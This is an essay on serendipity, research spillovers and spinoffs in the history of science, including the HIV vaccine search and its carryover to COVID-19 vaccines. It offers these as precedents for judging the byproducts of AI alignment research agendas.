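# Spinoffs and serendipity in the history of science as precedents for alignment byproducts

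## What counts as a byproduct, a spinoff or a serendipitous discovery

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of this work belongs to alignment agendas, research programmes that each propose a way to achieve this. An agenda can fail because its approach doesn't work or because its researchers leave for other work, yet still produce a theorem, a piece of software or an experimental method that other researchers use. Anyone who funds or joins an agenda has to decide how to interpret such results. They might be luck, in which case they don't help predict what the next agenda will produce. Serious research might produce them regularly, in which case every agenda deserves some extra credit in advance. Or supporters might be exaggerating their value afterwards to make a failure look better than it was.

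Alignment is a young field with few finished cases. Science and technology have a much longer record of useful side results, which sociologists and economists have studied for decades. Their terms for these results overlap, which causes some of the disagreement about the record.

### Byproducts, spinoffs, spillovers and serendipity

A byproduct of a research programme is a result that people value for a purpose other than the programme's stated goal. It need not be a surprise, since the programme's leaders may foresee a second use from the start.

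A spinoff is a product or process that came out of a space or defence programme and that people use outside it. NASA uses the word more narrowly, for commercial products that incorporate its technology or "know how" and benefit the public. When conservators used a NASA technology to restore fire-damaged artwork, the agency classed this as a "success" and not a spinoff, because the technology was not commercially available.

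Economists prefer the term "spillover" for a benefit of research that goes to a field, firm or problem other than the one that paid for it. Jaffe (1998), in *The Importance of "Spillovers" in the Policy Mission of the Advanced Technology Program*, separates three kinds. In a knowledge spillover, someone uses another's findings without paying their full value. In a market spillover, buyers get a better product than the price reflects. In a network spillover, each project is worth more because related projects exist, as with application software for a new operating system. One of Jaffe's examples of a knowledge spillover applies directly to failed agendas. A firm that abandons a line of research signals to others that the line is unproductive, which saves them the cost of finding out. By this account, a research programme can benefit others even if it produces no tools they can use.

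"Serendipity" is the oldest of these ideas and the most disputed. The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word in a letter of 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes who, "by accidents and sagacity", kept discovering things they had not set out to find, and he did not count finding something you were looking for as serendipity. The sociologist Robert K. Merton brought the word into social science in 1945. Three years later, as Foster and Ellis recount in *Serendipity and its study* (2014), he described how research meant to test one hypothesis can yield a "fortuitous by product", an unanticipated observation that conflicts with prevailing theory or established facts and matters for theory in general. Merton came to think Walpole's rule too restrictive for science. The broad modern sense,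 an unexpected and beneficial discovery made in the course of research, does not settle whether a discovery counts if the researcher was looking for it.

### Yaqub's types and mechanisms

This disagreement matters because it determines which cases are included. Ohid Yaqub, who studies research policy at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive and compiled 118 examples that someone had called serendipitous. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, sorts them by whether the search targeted a defined problem and whether the discovery solved that problem or a different one. For untargeted searches, which have no original problem, he asks instead whether the problem that the discovery solved already existed or emerged later.

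| Type | Targeted search? | What the find solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | In the 1850s Perkin was looking for a synthetic version of the malaria drug quinine and stumbled on a coal-tar dye |
| Mertonian | Yes | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | Goodyear, after years of trying to make rubber heat-stable, accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
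| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | In 1879 Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and traced it to saccharin |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came along later | In 1903 Benedictus dropped a flask that broke but kept its shape; he later learned of injuries from flying glass in car accidents, and made safety glass |

Vannevar Bush argued in his 1945 blueprint for American science policy that useful discoveries often come from remote sources. Paula Stephan wrote of research "finding answers to questions not yet posed".

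Only the Walpolian type, in which a search for one thing finds another, is clearly a byproduct. Goodyear's accident was an ordinary success because he found what he was looking for, and classing it as a byproduct too would count it twice. Fahlberg and Benedictus had no stated goal to which their discoveries could be incidental. An alignment agenda has a stated goal, so its useful incidental results should mostly be Walpolian.

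Yaqub acknowledges, though, that the boundaries are soft. Goodyear seems to have had no target if one looks only at the moment at the stove. A sugar import company paid for Fahlberg's broad remit, which makes his search look rather more targeted than the table suggests. Teflon's classification changes over time. Plunkett wanted a non-toxic refrigerant and got a polymer that was too expensive to use until the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that would resist a corrosive gas. Alignment results are hard to classify in the same way. If an agenda's aim is described as "understanding how learning systems behave", almost anything useful counts as intended, whereas a narrow description of the same agenda turns most of its output into byproducts.

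Yaqub also describes four mechanisms by which such finds come about:

- Theory-led serendipity depends on an expectation for the observation to violate. The chemists who discovered uranium fission had asked a clear question, whether irradiated uranium yields radium, and so could recognise a strange answer.
- Observer-led serendipity depends on who is looking, and with what habits and instruments. About 500 people heard the lecture at which Ramsay lit up his newly discovered gases, but only Claude saw a commercial lamp in the neon.
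- The error-borne kind comes from spills, contamination and forgotten dishes. The physicist Max Delbrück recommended "limited sloppiness", loose enough to let something odd happen and controlled enough to trace the cause.
- Network-emergent serendipity depends on contact between people. Penzias and Wilson could make sense of the background radiation in their antenna only after they had talked to other physicists.

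Yaqub thinks each mechanism is necessary to some degree and none is likely to be enough alone. The discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers shows how they combine. Robin Warren was a pathologist, trained to record what he saw and not committed to the gastroenterologists' view that the stomach was sterile. His colleague Barry Marshall failed for months to grow the bacteria because the laboratory threw its plates away after two days. He succeeded when somebody left a batch in the incubator over an Easter weekend.

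This taxonomy shows which kinds of discovery can happen but not how often they do, because Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible. Merton had left himself notes to check many of the anecdotes, but he never verified most of them. Yaqub found no clear association between types and mechanisms (chi-squared 10.82, p = 0.28), but this result is weak evidence because the cases were unverified. The paper's more lasting contribution is to an argument about policy. Defenders of curiosity-driven science, including Bush, have cited serendipity as a reason not to aim research at goals, but Walpolian and Mertonian discoveries come from targeted research. If such discoveries are as common there as elsewhere, serendipity gives no special support to untargeted research, or to use-inspired basic research, which seeks fundamental understanding but is also chosen by funders for its practical use.

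### Luck, skill and hindsight

In most accounts, serendipity is more than luck, because someone has to notice the odd result and do something with it. In *Towards a theory of serendipity*, Busch (2022) names agency, surprise and value as the three conditions that distinguish it from luck and from targeted innovation.

The condition of value causes the most difficulty for anyone learning from past cases. Copeland (2017), in *On Serendipity in Science*, argues that people can apply the label only in retrospect, once a valuable outcome exists. In her best example, Thomas and Kellner noticed at almost the same time that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy after a dose of the enzyme papain. Both were surprised and thought the effect worth pursuing, but only Thomas eventually traced it to a discovery about cartilage, while Kellner turned to other research. Their original observations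 barely differed, yet only Thomas's counts as serendipitous. A collection of serendipitous discoveries therefore leaves out nearly all cases like Kellner's, and without them nobody can calculate how often a promising anomaly leads to a valuable outcome.

A account of serendipity is partly a story told afterwards, since it can be told only once the outcome is known. That does not make it false, but the retelling can hide accidents or embellish them. Merton and his co-author Elinor Barber, quoted in Heinze (2005), *Pattern of accidental discoveries in science*, held that the tidy form of scientific papers tends "to falsify retrospectively" the route to a result, which hides accidents. Scientists may also fear that an accident will look like less of an achievement. Newton's apple is the standard example of an embellished accident.

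Foster and Ellis report two attempts to measure how common serendipity is. Both used *Citation Classics*, a series in which scientists looked back on their heavily cited papers. Campanario found some mention of serendipity in 17 of 205 commentaries, or 8.3%. McBirnie, who searched for the word and its variants, got 1.5%, even though the series encouraged contributors to mention such episodes. These figures reflect what successful scientists chose to report about successful papers, so they can't establish the true rate, but they make it harder to claim, based on anecdotes, that serendipity happens all the time.

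### Four tests for a claimed byproduct

A claim that a programme "gave us" something useful usually runs several claims together. Four questions pull them apart.

1. Was the result unplanned?
2. Did the programme cause it?
3. Would it have come anyway, and if so, how much later?
4. Is its value positive after subtracting any harm?

A planned benefit can be just as valuable as an accidental one, but it supports a different conclusion. It shows that people who aim at a second use can reach it, and gives no reason to expect accidental benefits from programmes with only one aim. It can be hard to decide whose plan matters. Yaqub points out that funders may have hoped for a crossover all along, and that researchers may know of several promising avenues and disclose only some. Proposals are unreliable evidence because they record what an applicant thought would win funding. According to NASA's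 *About Spinoff*, Congress told the agency at its creation to spread its innovations as widely as possible, and the agency has run a technology transfer programme since 1964. A product that reached the market through that programme is therefore the output of a second mission. The best way to check whether a benefit was planned is to find a statement of aims that predates the result. An alignment agenda should offer one, since by definition it has a stated route.

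It is easy to mistake contact between a programme and a product for causation. The criteria in NASA's *You Can Be Featured in Spinoff*, which date from the 2000s, cover products that a firm designed for the agency and then sold, design changes to existing products, and successful businesses that former employees started with expertise gained at NASA. NASA's *Spinoff 2026* (2026) still counts those businesses, along with products whose makers used the agency's data or software. Some of these would easily pass a causal test and others would not, but the criteria do not separate them.

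Historians may not be able to divide the credit for a discovery. In Copeland's account of the isolation of vitamin C, a former student of one laboratory happened to join Albert Szent-Györgyi's and tested the chemical that Szent-Györgyi had isolated. Several such accidents contributed to the result, and the historian Howard Gest concluded that none of them was the crucial one. When several contributions were each necessary, every contributor can truthfully claim the whole discovery, so adding up the claims counts the same discovery several times.

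A programme can also cause a discovery that would have been made later without it, in which case its counterfactual value is only the time it saved. Yaqub dropped eight cases from his database because their sole claim to serendipity was that several people had made the same discovery independently. Such duplicates suggest that a programme behind one of these discoveries may have added little beyond speed. Penzias and Wilson found the background radiation by accident, but Gamow had predicted it some two decades earlier, so a deliberate search could plausibly have found it anyway.

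The same problem arises with funding, where it can be put in numbers. Jaffe imagines a company that would have spent $500,000 a year on a project alone. A government programme joins in, the budget rises to $600,000, and the two split the cost equally. The public now pays $300,000 for $100,000 of additional research, or about 33 cents of extra research per public dollar. The project does move faster, so its managers can truthfully say that the grant accelerated it. Jaffe was analysing the Advanced Technology Program, an American grant scheme. In surveys, most of its grant recipients said that their projects would otherwise have been slower or would never have started. Jaffe notes that applicants have every incentive to understate how much public money displaces their own.

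The literature on serendipity tends to skip the last question, because it defines serendipitous discoveries as fortunate. Yaqub asks for whom they are fortunate, and gives the example of an alcoholic who wins a bottle of whiskey in a raffle. In economics, Jaffe notes that a product can earn high returns for its maker and still have negative net spillovers if it drives out a close substitute. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured two effects of a firm's research on other American firms: the knowledge gained by firms working on similar technology, and the business lost by rivals in the same product market. The gains outweighed the losses by enough that the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

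That average is reassuring for commercial research, where people usually want more and better products, but it transfers poorly to alignment. A training method that began in an alignment agenda may make AI systems more capable as well as easier to direct. A company that sells those systems will see the added capability as purely a benefit, while someone who took up the agenda out of fear of more capable systems may have to count it as a harm.

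## Theories of why directed research produces unplanned results

Stories about serendipity can't show how often byproducts occur, but a theory of why they occur would at least narrow down where to look for them. Several of the main theories came out of an argument about public funding for science. Near the end of the Second World War, the American government had to decide whether to keep paying for science in peacetime and, if so, who would choose the projects.

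### Bush, Kilgore and the disease lobbies

Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which oversaw much of America's wartime research. In July 1945 he sent the president a plan for peacetime, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which the National Science Foundation has since reissued (NSF 2023). Bush argued that new products and treatments depend on general knowledge of nature, which comes from "basic research", meaning research done without thought of practical ends. But he said nobody can tell beforehand what knowledge a given problem will need. Discoveries that matter to medicine had often come from "remote and unexpected sources", and he thought that progress on cancer and heart disease would probably come from work unrelated to either. He therefore recommended that the government fund basic science broadly and let university scientists pick their own problems.

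Bush was certain that some fraction of basic research projects would yield something very useful, although nobody could accurately predict what any one of them would yield. If he was right, a funder could count on some rate of useful surprises without being able to name one in advance. Bush did not estimate that rate.

He was also less hostile to planning than his reputation suggests. He wrote that penicillin reached the troops quickly because the government had coordinated its development, and he welcomed coordinated attacks on special problems in peacetime too. He thought planning worked best once somebody had made the discovery.

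Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, had a rival plan. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, Kilgore wanted more planning from the top, attention to applied as well as basic problems, and more direct political accountability. His side had good evidence from the war. The government's wartime medical committee had set priorities with the military, managed the work from the laboratory through to manufacture, and delivered mass-produced penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments. Bush replied that these advances drew on a backlog of basic research from before the war. Both readings fit the facts. A crash programme can use up such a backlog without replacing it, so a few good years don't show how well planning would work over several decades.

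The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which became the main American funder of medical research, began its grants programme on Bush's principles. Its first director of grants, Cassius Van Slyke, wrote in 1946 that the war had forced researchers to pass by promising "bypaths", which quite often lead to more important findings than the original line of research. This is an odd argument for undirected research, because Van Slyke was describing people who start with one aim and are free to leave it for another. That is close to what Yaqub calls Walpolian serendipity.

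On this view, permission to change course produces byproducts. This permission became a political issue in the 1960s, when Congressman Lawrence Fountain complained that NIH let grant holders alter approved projects as they liked. He thought the agency had paid for a project and should approve any changes to it. A funder who follows Fountain's rule should expect fewer byproducts, whether the original goal was practical or purely scientific.

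Disease advocates later took up Kilgore's side of the argument. During the War on Cancer, the health campaigner Mary Lasker and her allies were so frustrated by NIH's preference for basic research that they tried to separate the National Cancer Institute from NIH. After AIDS and breast cancer groups won research money in the 1980s and 1990s, other groups pressed Congress to direct funds to their own diseases. The advocates argued that scientists ran the review process to support good science, so patients' needs would count only if outsiders insisted on them.

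NIH's spokesmen answered that cancer research benefits from work on other diseases, as *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) recounts. This is a reason to fund research on more than one disease, but not to prefer untargeted research, since the helpful work on another disease may have been just as targeted. It also doesn't refute the advocates, because a cancer programme can speed up cancer treatment and also help people with diabetes. The disagreement is over how much of the benefit goes to the targeted disease, and how much would have gone to it if scientists had chosen the projects themselves.

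### Polanyi's jigsaw

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi went further than Bush and argued that guiding science towards public benefit was impossible. He used the analogy of a jigsaw puzzle to explain why.

Polanyi thought that published results coordinate scientists much as prices coordinate buyers and sellers. He compared scientists to helpers who have to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces among them and sending them to separate rooms would be useless, because few of the pieces in any one pile would fit together, and giving everyone a full set would be only slightly better. The helpers do best working in sight of one another, so that whenever one places a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. Nobody knows the final picture, so nobody can usefully hand out instructions, and a manager who tried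 would limit the group to what he could work out alone.

Michael Polanyi concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He argued that science advances by unpredictable steps and that practical benefits are incidental to those steps, which makes the benefits "doubly unpredictable".

Polanyi's main example is relativity. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC panel when someone asked what technical uses Einstein's theory might have, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it seems, because the use was foreseeable by then: the Manhattan Project already had tens of thousands of people working on the bomb in secret. Polanyi's argument is stronger for Einstein, who could not have foreseen the bomb when he began, since by Polanyi's count a dozen or more major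 discoveries still had to come first. A claim that nobody could have predicted a payoff should therefore specify a date, because the same payoff may be impossible to foresee at the start of a programme and fairly obvious near the end.

Polanyi's other evidence is a failed attempt at planning. In 1945 a government grants committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that British universities should support. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. It recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, and nobody told him of this at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. He took this to demonstrate that central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices. One advisory exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the universities could ignore it.

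He also set aside industrial and government laboratories, where much directed research takes place, so his theory applies only indirectly to a programme with a practical goal. Still, the jigsaw suggests that a programme that publishes as it goes should leave more for others to use than an equally good one that keeps its results private, because other people can only use the pieces they can see.

### Nelson, Arrow and the problem of who pays

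Economists reached a conclusion close to Bush's without claiming that planning fails. In a 1959 paper, Richard Nelson asked why a profit-seeking firm would pay for basic research. In an invented example, a project costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of producing a result worth $10 million in each of ten industries. Its expected value to society is 10 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $20 million, so the project is worth doing. A firm that sells in only two of the industries can expect at most $4 million and will turn it down, while a firm active in all ten might accept. Nelson therefore expected firms with interests in many fields to do more basic research than specialised ones.

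Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of knowledge and expected markets to invest too little in it. Research is risky, and inventors can't insure themselves fully against failure. Knowledge is cheap to copy, so they capture only part of its value. If they can charge for it, they shut out people who could have used it at almost no extra cost. Arrow thought the shortfall would be worst for basic research, because its results are mostly inputs to other research and their value is especially hard to guess.

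On this account, whether a result counts as a byproduct depends partly on who funds the research. The specialised firm sees eight of the ten possible uses as lucky gains for others, while a government interested in all ten sees them as ordinary returns. By the same argument, any funder with a single goal, such as a charity for one disease, will also undervalue broad research.

Both papers are theoretical. The hypothetical project is worth funding only because it has ten possible uses, each with a 20% chance. With three uses, its expected value would fall to $6 million, and society would be right to refuse it too. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson still described the range of inventions that basic research makes possible as unpredictable but often large. His one change of mind was that basic results can sometimes be patented, which he thought had caused problems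 because wide use depends on keeping them public.

### Stokes's quadrants

Bush, Polanyi and the economists all rely on a distinction between basic and applied research. Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, traced the usual version to two rules in Bush's report. The first is that the search for understanding and the search for use conflict, so applied work drives out pure work wherever the two mix. The second is that basic research, if protected from practical demands, sets the pace of technology. Together they describe research as a single line, along which knowledge flows from basic research to applied research, development and finally products.

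Stokes replaced the line from basic to applied research with a table that classifies research separately by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researchers consider its use.

| | Use not considered | Use considered |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek understanding** | No standard name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

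Niels Bohr wanted to know how atoms are built and had no product in mind, while Thomas Edison wanted electric lighting he could sell and took little interest in the wider science. Louis Pasteur is hard to place on Bush's single line from basic to applied research. He worked on spoiled wine, diseased silkworms and rabies because brewers, farmers and patients needed help, and in doing so he helped to found microbiology. Putting him in the middle of the line implies that he was half interested in understanding and half in use, when he was fully committed to both. Practical problems also led him to the basic science, which is the reverse of the direction Bush described.

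Bush had noticed research of this kind. He wrote that most government science had practical objectives but often involved long-term fundamental investigation. He called it "intermediate" because he placed all research on a single scale from pure to applied.

The table doesn't cover byproducts directly, but one guess from it is that failed programmes in Pasteur's quadrant yield more of them than failed programmes in Edison's. When a programme of use-inspired basic research misses its practical goal, what its researchers learned about how the world works is still available, and general knowledge is often useful for other problems. A purely applied programme that fails may leave only a device that doesn't work.

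Edison's own career shows why this is only a guess. He stands for pure applied research, yet his work produced an important byproduct. In the 1880s, while trying to stop his bulbs from blackening, he noticed a current flowing through the vacuum inside them. He patented a device based on this effect but did not pursue it further. Two decades later, John Ambrose Fleming used the effect to build the first vacuum tube, which was the start of electronics.

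One anecdote can't settle the matter either way. Stokes sorted research by motive but did not count the results from each quadrant. Motives are also hard to classify, since the same project can fall in different quadrants depending on whether one considers the scientist's motive or the sponsor's.

### Novelty search

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley ran controlled comparisons between searching for a goal and ignoring it, which historians can't do. Their *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) proposes that most ambitious objectives don't reveal the steps that lead to them. The best-known evidence comes from their *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), in which simulated robots had to find their way through a maze.

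A small neural network steered each robot. The program started with a population of simple networks, let each one drive for a fixed time, scored it, and bred new networks, with random changes, from the high scorers. Only the scoring method differed between conditions.

- Under the objective rule, a robot's score rose as its final distance from the goal fell.
- Under the novelty rule, the score was the robot's average distance from the k most similar results: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ). Here x is the place where the robot stopped, and the μᵢ are the nearest stopping places among current robots and an archive of earlier ones. A robot did well by ending up somewhere new, whether or not that was closer to the goal.
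- As a check, a third condition gave out scores at random.

The medium maze had a few dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to move through areas that scored much worse before it could reach the exit. Lehman and Stanley then removed two walls from the hard maze so that robots could wander outside.

| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty | Objective | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
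| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

Even on the medium maze, the novelty rule needed only about a third as many trials as aiming for the goal. On the hard maze, aiming for the goal worked no better than scoring at random.

The dead ends explain why. A robot that drives into a dead end beside the goal stops very close to it in a straight line, so it gets a high score and many descendants. Any descendant that backs out ends up further from the goal, scores worse and dies out, so the population stays in the dead end. Under the novelty rule, stopping in a dead end earns a high score only for the first few visitors. Once it is crowded, robots that stop elsewhere score better, and some of those places are on the route to the exit. The novelty rule also did better when the same researchers evolved a simulated two-legged walker,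 producing an average walk of 4.04 metres against 2.88 for the objective rule.

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman apply the argument to human pursuits. They point out that jazz and blues led to rock and roll, although nobody was aiming for it. However, the maze experiment is weak evidence about research funding.

The designers chose a maze in which straight-line distance to the exit was a misleading score. Distance measured along the corridors would have led the robots to the exit. Scientists who keep getting stuck can change how they measure progress, which these robots could not. The novelty rule also depended on the maze's walls. With two of them removed, it failed 95 times in 100, because a robot could always find somewhere new by driving off into empty space. The space of possible research projects looks more like the open maze than the closed one. The program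 could also run up to 250,000 trials per run, and checking each robot against the goal took no effort. In science, a trial may take years and recognising a success can be the hardest part, as it was for the two researchers who saw the same floppy rabbit ears.

Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is simply better than objective-based search. They suggested using novelty search to find rough solutions that objective-based search could then refine.

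The experiment also doesn't directly concern byproducts, because it measured how often a search reached its original goal. But where the robots stopped has some bearing on byproducts. The robots ended up spread fairly evenly through the maze under the novelty rule, but bunched around the dead ends under the objective rule. The objective-driven runs would therefore have had less to offer anyone who wanted something from another part of the maze. This gives some reason to expect that a programme held tightly to one measure of progress will leave fewer byproducts, and that they will resemble one another.

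### What could prove each theory wrong

Bush's theory would be weakened if the research behind important technologies had been aimed at those technologies all along. It also implies that basic projects should produce results far from their starting point much more often than applied projects do, so the small differences that Aslan and colleagues found among medical grants already count somewhat against it. Kilgore and the disease advocates thought research could be steered, which can be tested by looking at what happens when a disease gets more money. If the extra results are no more likely to concern that disease than any other, steering doesn't work. If they do concern it, and other fields don't suffer, then Polanyi was wrong to say that nobody can shape science. His jigsaw analogy would also be doubtful if secret programmes produced as many byproducts as open ones.

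Nelson and Arrow would be wrong if the sponsors of basic research kept nearly all of its value, or if specialised firms paid for as much of it as diversified ones. Stokes denied that practical aims crowd out understanding. His view would be hard to maintain if projects with a practical aim regularly added less to basic knowledge than similar projects without one. Lehman and Stanley's claim about objectives is the hardest to test outside a computer, because it applies only to ambitious goals whose intermediate steps nobody knows. It would be much weaker if programmes with distant goals succeeded as often under strict milestones as they did when researchers were free to explore.

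## Case histories of programmes that missed their goal and left useful results

A faded alignment agenda resembles a programme that worked seriously towards a stated goal for years without reaching it, but left results that other people still use. Two examples are the search for an HIV vaccine and the mathematician David Hilbert's attempt, in the 1920s, to prove that mathematics is free of contradictions. Most people get their ideas about byproducts from the histories of single programmes, but the best-known examples come from successes such as the Moon landings, which are a looser match.

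### The search for an HIV vaccine

In April 1984 the American health secretary announced that an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing within two years. There is still no effective vaccine, and *Understanding the performance of HIV-1 viral vector vaccines* (2026) describes the need for one as urgent. In *The Repeated Setbacks of HIV Vaccine Development Laid the Groundwork*, Harris (2021) argues that the failures prepared the technology for the COVID-19 vaccines.

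HIV is unusually hard to vaccinate against. Older vaccines used a killed or weakened virus, but researchers thought both too risky for HIV, since a killed vaccine might still contain some live virus and a weakened strain might mutate back into a harmful one. HIV also changes so fast that, by one estimate, a single patient carries more genetic variety than all the world's influenza in a season. Researchers therefore had to try new designs.

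| Trial | Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX B/B | Purified gp120, a protein from HIV's surface | No protection among about 5,400 volunteers |
| AIDSVAX B/E | gp120 from two HIV subtypes | No protection among about 2,500 people in Bangkok who injected drugs |
| STEP | Ad5, a common-cold virus, carrying HIV genes | No protection, and at least double the risk for participants already immune to Ad5 |
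| RV144 | A canarypox virus carrying HIV genes, plus AIDSVAX B/E | About 31% protection at best, too weak to use |
| HVTN 505 | Loops of DNA, then Ad5 | No protection |
| Uhambo | Canarypox plus a different gp120 | No protection; ended February 2020 |
| Imbokodo | Ad26, another cold virus, plus a related protein | No significant protection; ended August 2021 |
| Mosaico | Ad26 with a different booster | No protection; ended January 2023 |

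Each failure shaped later attempts. The AIDSVAX vaccines produced antibodies but no protection, so researchers turned to viral vectors, harmless viruses that carry genes from a dangerous one into the body, to also stimulate the immune cells that destroy infected cells. Many STEP volunteers had already caught the vector, Ad5, as a cold, and their immune systems may have attacked it instead of learning to recognise HIV. Later trials used canarypox and then Ad26, which fewer people have been exposed to. The DNA in HVTN 505 may have failed because it has to reach the cell's nucleus. That increased interest in messenger RNA (mRNA), which only has to get inside the cell.

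Harris argues that rival vaccine companies learned from one another's failures, even though patents and trade secrets protect so much of their research, because large clinical trials are public. He draws a parallel with heart drugs. In December 2006 Pfizer halted a trial of a cholesterol drug because 82 people taking it had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Merck, which was developing a similar drug, apparently responded by designing a smaller trial in high-risk patients, and its main trial came about four years late. This is the knowledge spillover that Jaffe expected from abandoned research, and it depends on outsiders being able to see the failure.

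### What carried over to the COVID-19 vaccines

The Ad26 vector is the best-documented technical link between HIV vaccine research and a COVID-19 vaccine. Dan Barouch's laboratory in Boston spent more than a decade on an HIV vaccine that used the vector, according to Harvard's *Dan Barouch and the birth of the J&J COVID vaccine* (2021). When Chinese scientists released the coronavirus's genome on 10 January 2020, his group started work the same night. That work led to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which American regulators authorised about 13 months later. Mitchell and Meck (2021), in *FDA grants third COVID-19 vaccine, developed in part at BIDMC*, quote Barouch crediting the speed partly to his earlier research on HIV and Zika.

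Harris also mistakenly counts the AstraZeneca vaccine as a descendant of the STEP trial, because he gives its vector as Ad5. The vaccine used a chimpanzee virus, ChAdOx1. *mRNA and Adenoviral Vector Vaccine Platforms Utilized in COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) describes how Oxford's Jenner Institute developed that vector after similar viruses showed promise in malaria research. Dicks, Spencer and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Chimpanzee Adenovirus Vector with Low Human Seroprevalence*, wanted a virus to which few people were already immune. Existing immunity to the vector had been a problem in the STEP trial, so HIV research may have had some indirect influence, but Harris documents none.

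HIV researchers also worked on designing the protein that a vaccine presents to the immune system. HIV and the coronaviruses both carry a surface protein that changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell. The antibodies that block infection mostly recognise the shape before fusion, but a protein made for a vaccine tends to change into the later shape or fall apart. Sanders and Moore (2021), in *Virus vaccines*, describe a remedy they helped develop. In 2002 their group replaced one amino acid in the HIV protein with proline, a stiff amino acid that hinders the change in shape. Other researchers made a similar substitution in 2015 for RSV, a virus that can cause severe chest infections in young children. In 2017 substituting two prolines raised the yield of the MERS coronavirus protein 50-fold. Several groups made the same two changes to the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein in early 2020, and the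 Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson vaccines all use them.

Jason McLellan, whose laboratory made the coronavirus version, gives a different ancestry. In Oldach's interview *What's in the structural vaccine designer's toolbox?* (2022), he names the RSV protein made by Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine company, as "our inspiration" and does not mention HIV. Sanders and Moore themselves cite a 1998 influenza study that had already used prolines to block the change of shape. The step from RSV to coronaviruses is therefore well documented, but the evidence for the step from HIV to RSV is mainly similarity: the two prolines sit in equivalent positions, and the RSV designers used other methods that had worked on HIV. The RSV work also has an institutional link to HIV, because McLellan did some of it at the NIH's Vaccine Research Center, which President Clinton had announced in 1997 as a centre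 for AIDS vaccine research.

mRNA vaccines are a weaker example. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that chemically modified RNA does not set off the immune reaction that would otherwise stop it from working. Weissman had hoped to make an HIV vaccine. But Casadevall (2021), in *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science*, traces the vaccines to at least four lines of research, in molecular biology, lipid chemistry, microbiology and immunology, and reports that most development of mRNA vaccines before the pandemic was for cancer. The first mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease to reach human trials was for rabies.

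The trial networks are the best-documented result. In July 2020 Fred Hutch (2020), a Seattle cancer centre, announced that it would coordinate vaccine trials for a new American COVID-19 network. The government had formed it from four existing networks, three of which worked on HIV. The new network had more than 100 sites and planned at least five large trials. The announcement came before any COVID-19 vaccine had succeeded, so hindsight can't have shaped it. But Pfizer ran its main trial outside the network, so a large company could evidently manage without it.

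### How much credit the HIV search deserves

By February 2022, 143 COVID-19 vaccines had reached clinical trials or general use. Harris reports that 119 of them, or 83%, used technologies that "could be traced back to prototypes tested in HIV vaccine trials". He counts a vaccine if an HIV trial used the same type, without showing that its developers learned anything from that trial. The largest group is 47 vaccines made from purified viral protein, which he traces to AIDSVAX. But regulators had licensed a hepatitis B vaccine made from a single viral protein in 1986, as Casadevall notes, years before the AIDSVAX trials. Without the 47 protein vaccines, the count falls to 72 of 143, or about half.

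Harris considers the objection that research on SARS, MERS and Ebola prepared the way. He replies that those vaccines drew on the same body of knowledge as the HIV work, and points out that an early experimental Ebola vaccine used Ad5. That is fair, but shared knowledge doesn't justify giving HIV research most of the credit. His own history includes a team that protected chimpanzees against hepatitis B with an engineered poxvirus in the 1980s, well before the HIV vector trials.

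A count of vaccines also doesn't measure how much each one mattered. Airfinity's *AstraZeneca and Pfizer/BioNTech saved over 12 million lives in the first year* (2022) estimates that AstraZeneca's vaccine saved 6.3 million lives and Pfizer's 5.9 million. BusinessWorld's *Medicine Cabinet* reports Airfinity's figures of 2 million for Sinovac and 1.7 million for Moderna. AstraZeneca and Sinovac account for slightly more than half of the lives saved across these four estimates. Neither vaccine used Ad26 or the proline change, and Sinovac's was a traditional killed-virus vaccine.

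Nobody planned the HIV work as preparation for a coronavirus, but by 2020 Barouch's laboratory was already adapting its methods to tuberculosis, dengue and influenza, so use against other diseases had become a goal in its own right. On causation, one of the four tests for a claimed byproduct, the evidence is good for Ad26 and the trial network and much weaker for the rest.

Some COVID-19 vaccines would almost certainly have arrived without the search for an HIV vaccine, so the counterfactual value of that search lies mostly in how much sooner they arrived. Even a small speedup mattered a great deal. Airfinity cites an Imperial College London estimate that vaccination saved 20 million lives in its first year, an average of more than 1.5 million a month. Harris does not estimate how many months the HIV work saved, so the size of the benefit remains a guess.

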